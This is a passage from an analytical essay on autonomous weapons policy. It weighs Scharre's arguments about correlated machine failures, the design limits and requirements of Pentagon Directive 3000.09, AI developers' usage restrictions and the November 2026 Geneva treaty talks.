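An autonomous weapon that fails less often than people could still do more harm if each failure causes many wrong attacks. Suppose people choose the wrong target in one of every 100 attacks, and an autonomous weapon has a serious failure once in 10,000. Over 10,000 attacks, people would choose the wrong target 100 times and the machine would fail once. If that one failure led to the 160 wrong attacks in the table above, the machine would do more harm than people. If each of the 20 drones carried only one missile, the failure could cause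 at most 20 wrong attacks, and the machine would do much less harm than people.

Scharre's point about human variety is also weaker than it looks, because Patriot crews had all learned to trust the computer and many of them might have made the same mistake. But each crew still had to make it separately, and the others could hear about one shootdown before they fired.

Military lawyers have also argued that a broad ban would rule out fairly safe uses. Michael Schmitt, a retired US Air Force lawyer, and Jeffrey Thurnher, then a US Army lawyer, made this case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They thought a weapon's lawfulness should depend on where and how a commander uses it. An autonomous attack on tanks in a remote desert, for example, may endanger no civilians. Sam Wallace, who had operated a US defence against rockets and mortars, called a proposed ban on offensive autonomous weapons "unrealistic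 and dangerous" in the title of a 2015 article.

Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons could be lawful in places without civilians, such as under the sea. This is a good argument against banning every such weapon on humanitarian grounds, but his concerns about friendly troops and escalation remain, because a weapon in an empty desert can still attack the wrong army's tanks.

Enemies can deceive people too, and they can hack or jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone without a link can't be attacked that way. Scharre replies that malware can still infect the drone during maintenance, for example from a USB drive, and that without a link nobody could regain control of it.

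His closest analogy for how opposing sides' machines might interact is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US Dow Jones index fell by almost 10% within minutes. An automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs made the fall worse. Investigators still disagree about the causes. Stock exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but opposing armies have no shared authority that can halt their machines.

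### Fast attacks and limits on the weapon

In some situations, waiting for human approval would be dangerous. A supersonic missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 km in five seconds. Scharre accepts this and reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire by themselves while a person watches. These systems operate in favourable conditions, because they protect crewed ships, bases or vehicles, target objects instead of people, and have someone nearby who can physically switch them off.

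This argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. A running soldier covers only about 25 metres in the same five seconds, so a defender usually has time to approve a shot. Scharre calls the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best".

The need for autonomy is greater when jamming cuts the link to an uncrewed craft. Scharre describes three settings for such a craft. A "fail-safe" craft attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" craft may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" craft may attack new targets of its own choosing. An armed force worried about losing contact can therefore choose one of the first two without giving the machine complete freedom.

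Designers can also limit where a weapon goes, how long it operates and how much ammunition it carries. The calculation above shows that these limits can make a large difference. They are probably the best practical answer to Scharre, who includes all three among the factors that determine how much damage a weapon can do.

Physical limits on a weapon can be more dependable than limits in its software. A weapon with one warhead cannot explode twice. A geographic boundary set in software works only if the weapon's navigation is working, so a failure like the F-22s' could make it useless. Even a strict limit does not make a weapon harmless, since the single warhead on the Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people.

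### Old rules and learned software

The F-22s, Patriot and NORAD's computers all followed rules that programmers had written. Their failures may therefore be poor evidence about weapons that learned to recognise targets from examples. In April 2026 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that engineers could at least trace an older system's mistake through its code, whereas learned software can be wrong with high confidence and give no warning.

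In a 2015 experiment that Scharre cites, researchers produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. A neural network, a type of software that learns from examples, identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A supervisor who knows how people make mistakes might not anticipate this kind of error.

Learned software may also avoid some of the older failures. A system with a fixed rule that anything fast is an attack boat will always fire at the ambulance launch, while one with a good image classifier might recognise the launch as an ambulance. Scharre acknowledges that more sophisticated systems can handle a wider range of situations.

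The older cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often a weapon that uses machine learning will choose the wrong target. They are more relevant to the rest of the system. An AI-guided drone still needs ordinary code to navigate, communicate and arm its warhead, and every copy of the drone may still run the same version of that code.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive already contains many of the measures that follow from these failures. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and checks for unexpected behaviour. If the software changes later, including through learning, testers have to make sure the safety features still work.

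It also requires designers to limit the consequences of failure. An autonomous weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls have to show trained operators what it is doing and give them a clear way to turn it off. A semi-autonomous weapon must not choose new targets by itself if it loses its communications link.

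The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves open what is appropriate and does not require a person to approve every attack. It also sets no maximum failure rate, so testers cannot tell from it how many trials without a failure are enough.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as the normal weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must agree before formal development begins, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy. Those two and the under secretary responsible for buying equipment must then approve the weapon before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior officials' review for an "urgent military need".

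It is hard to tell how well the review works. Breaking Defense quoted an older Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review each time. The department has since said little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why.

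A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS wants the new definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. This could bring more systems under review, although the government's main aim seems to be speed.

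The president's memorandum told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to use their judgement. He was right to ask, but his letter does not show that the revision will do either. A yearly review could also help the Pentagon add requirements when new kinds of failure appear.

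### The 2026 AI strategy and the certification proposal

The order to revise the directive followed a wider push to adopt AI quickly. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for adopting it at "wartime speed". ARI interprets the policy to mean that the department thinks moving slowly would do more harm than moving before it has settled questions of safety and reliability. There is a reasonable case for speed, because an enemy with faster weapons may win before the careful side has finished testing. But speed makes Scharre's problem worse if thousands of copies enter service before anyone has found their shared faults.

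The force that would use these weapons may soon have its own command. Vincent (2026) reported on the plans in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that December, two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to show that the system met standards for robustness, human oversight and other qualities. A standard document would list the tests, the training data, the known failures and the appropriate uses. This would give buyers much better information than a demonstration does. An important update could make the certificate out of date, so Congress would also need to require new tests after such updates.

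ARI also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive this minimum, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster. Five seconds can be useful if the person has good evidence. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the crew of a US F-15E were guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar when the picture became clearer, 12 seconds before impact. They saw what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left they steered the weapon into an empty field.

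The legal minimum would not ensure that operators understood the situation that clearly. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the computer's mistake. A pause probably helps most when it gives someone time to check a separate source.

### What AI developers will allow

Some limits come from the companies that make the models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated in February and March 2026, and the company sued.

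Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic knows its models well, so the warning deserves some weight, but it is a judgement, not a measured failure rate. It also covers only fully autonomous weapons, while US forces have reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran through Maven, a system that helps people find and choose targets.

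OpenAI accepted different terms. The parts of the contract it published bar the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval for every attack, so this restriction may rule out fewer uses than it appears to.

The Pentagon argued that decisions about lawful military use belong to the government, which answers to voters, and not to a supplier. This is a fair objection to letting companies write the rules of war. A supplier can still reasonably refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, as a tyre maker might refuse to approve its tyres for aircraft.

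### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, according to Khaama Press.

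The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". But the experts could equally produce a document that no government has to obey.

Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which retells a report in The Guardian. Diplomats told the newspaper that the Russians had not negotiated in good faith. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

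The United States also resisted a binding treaty, but the same diplomats said its delegates had looked for a compromise. The American delegation said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week. A joint statement by the two countries could matter a good deal because both are developing such weapons, but it would not be binding.

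Estimates of support for a treaty vary. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130. This is more than the convention's membership, so some supporters must be outside it. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, a weaker commitment than support for a binding one.

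The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. The first ban would probably weaken armed forces little if Scharre is right that fully autonomous weapons have low military value against people.

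Unpredictability is harder to define. Scharre points out that a complex weapon may behave predictably almost all the time, but that it is hard to know when it won't. A ban on any weapon that might surprise its users would cover Patriot, and probably every other complex weapon. Negotiators would have to specify how much testing is enough and how much damage from an undiscovered fault is acceptable.

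Anyone writing rules for autonomous weapons would have to decide how to check that governments obey them. Inspectors can count missiles, but to know whether a drone was autonomous they would have to read its software, which its owner could encrypt.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would prevent Russia from blocking the text. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the cluster munitions treaty.
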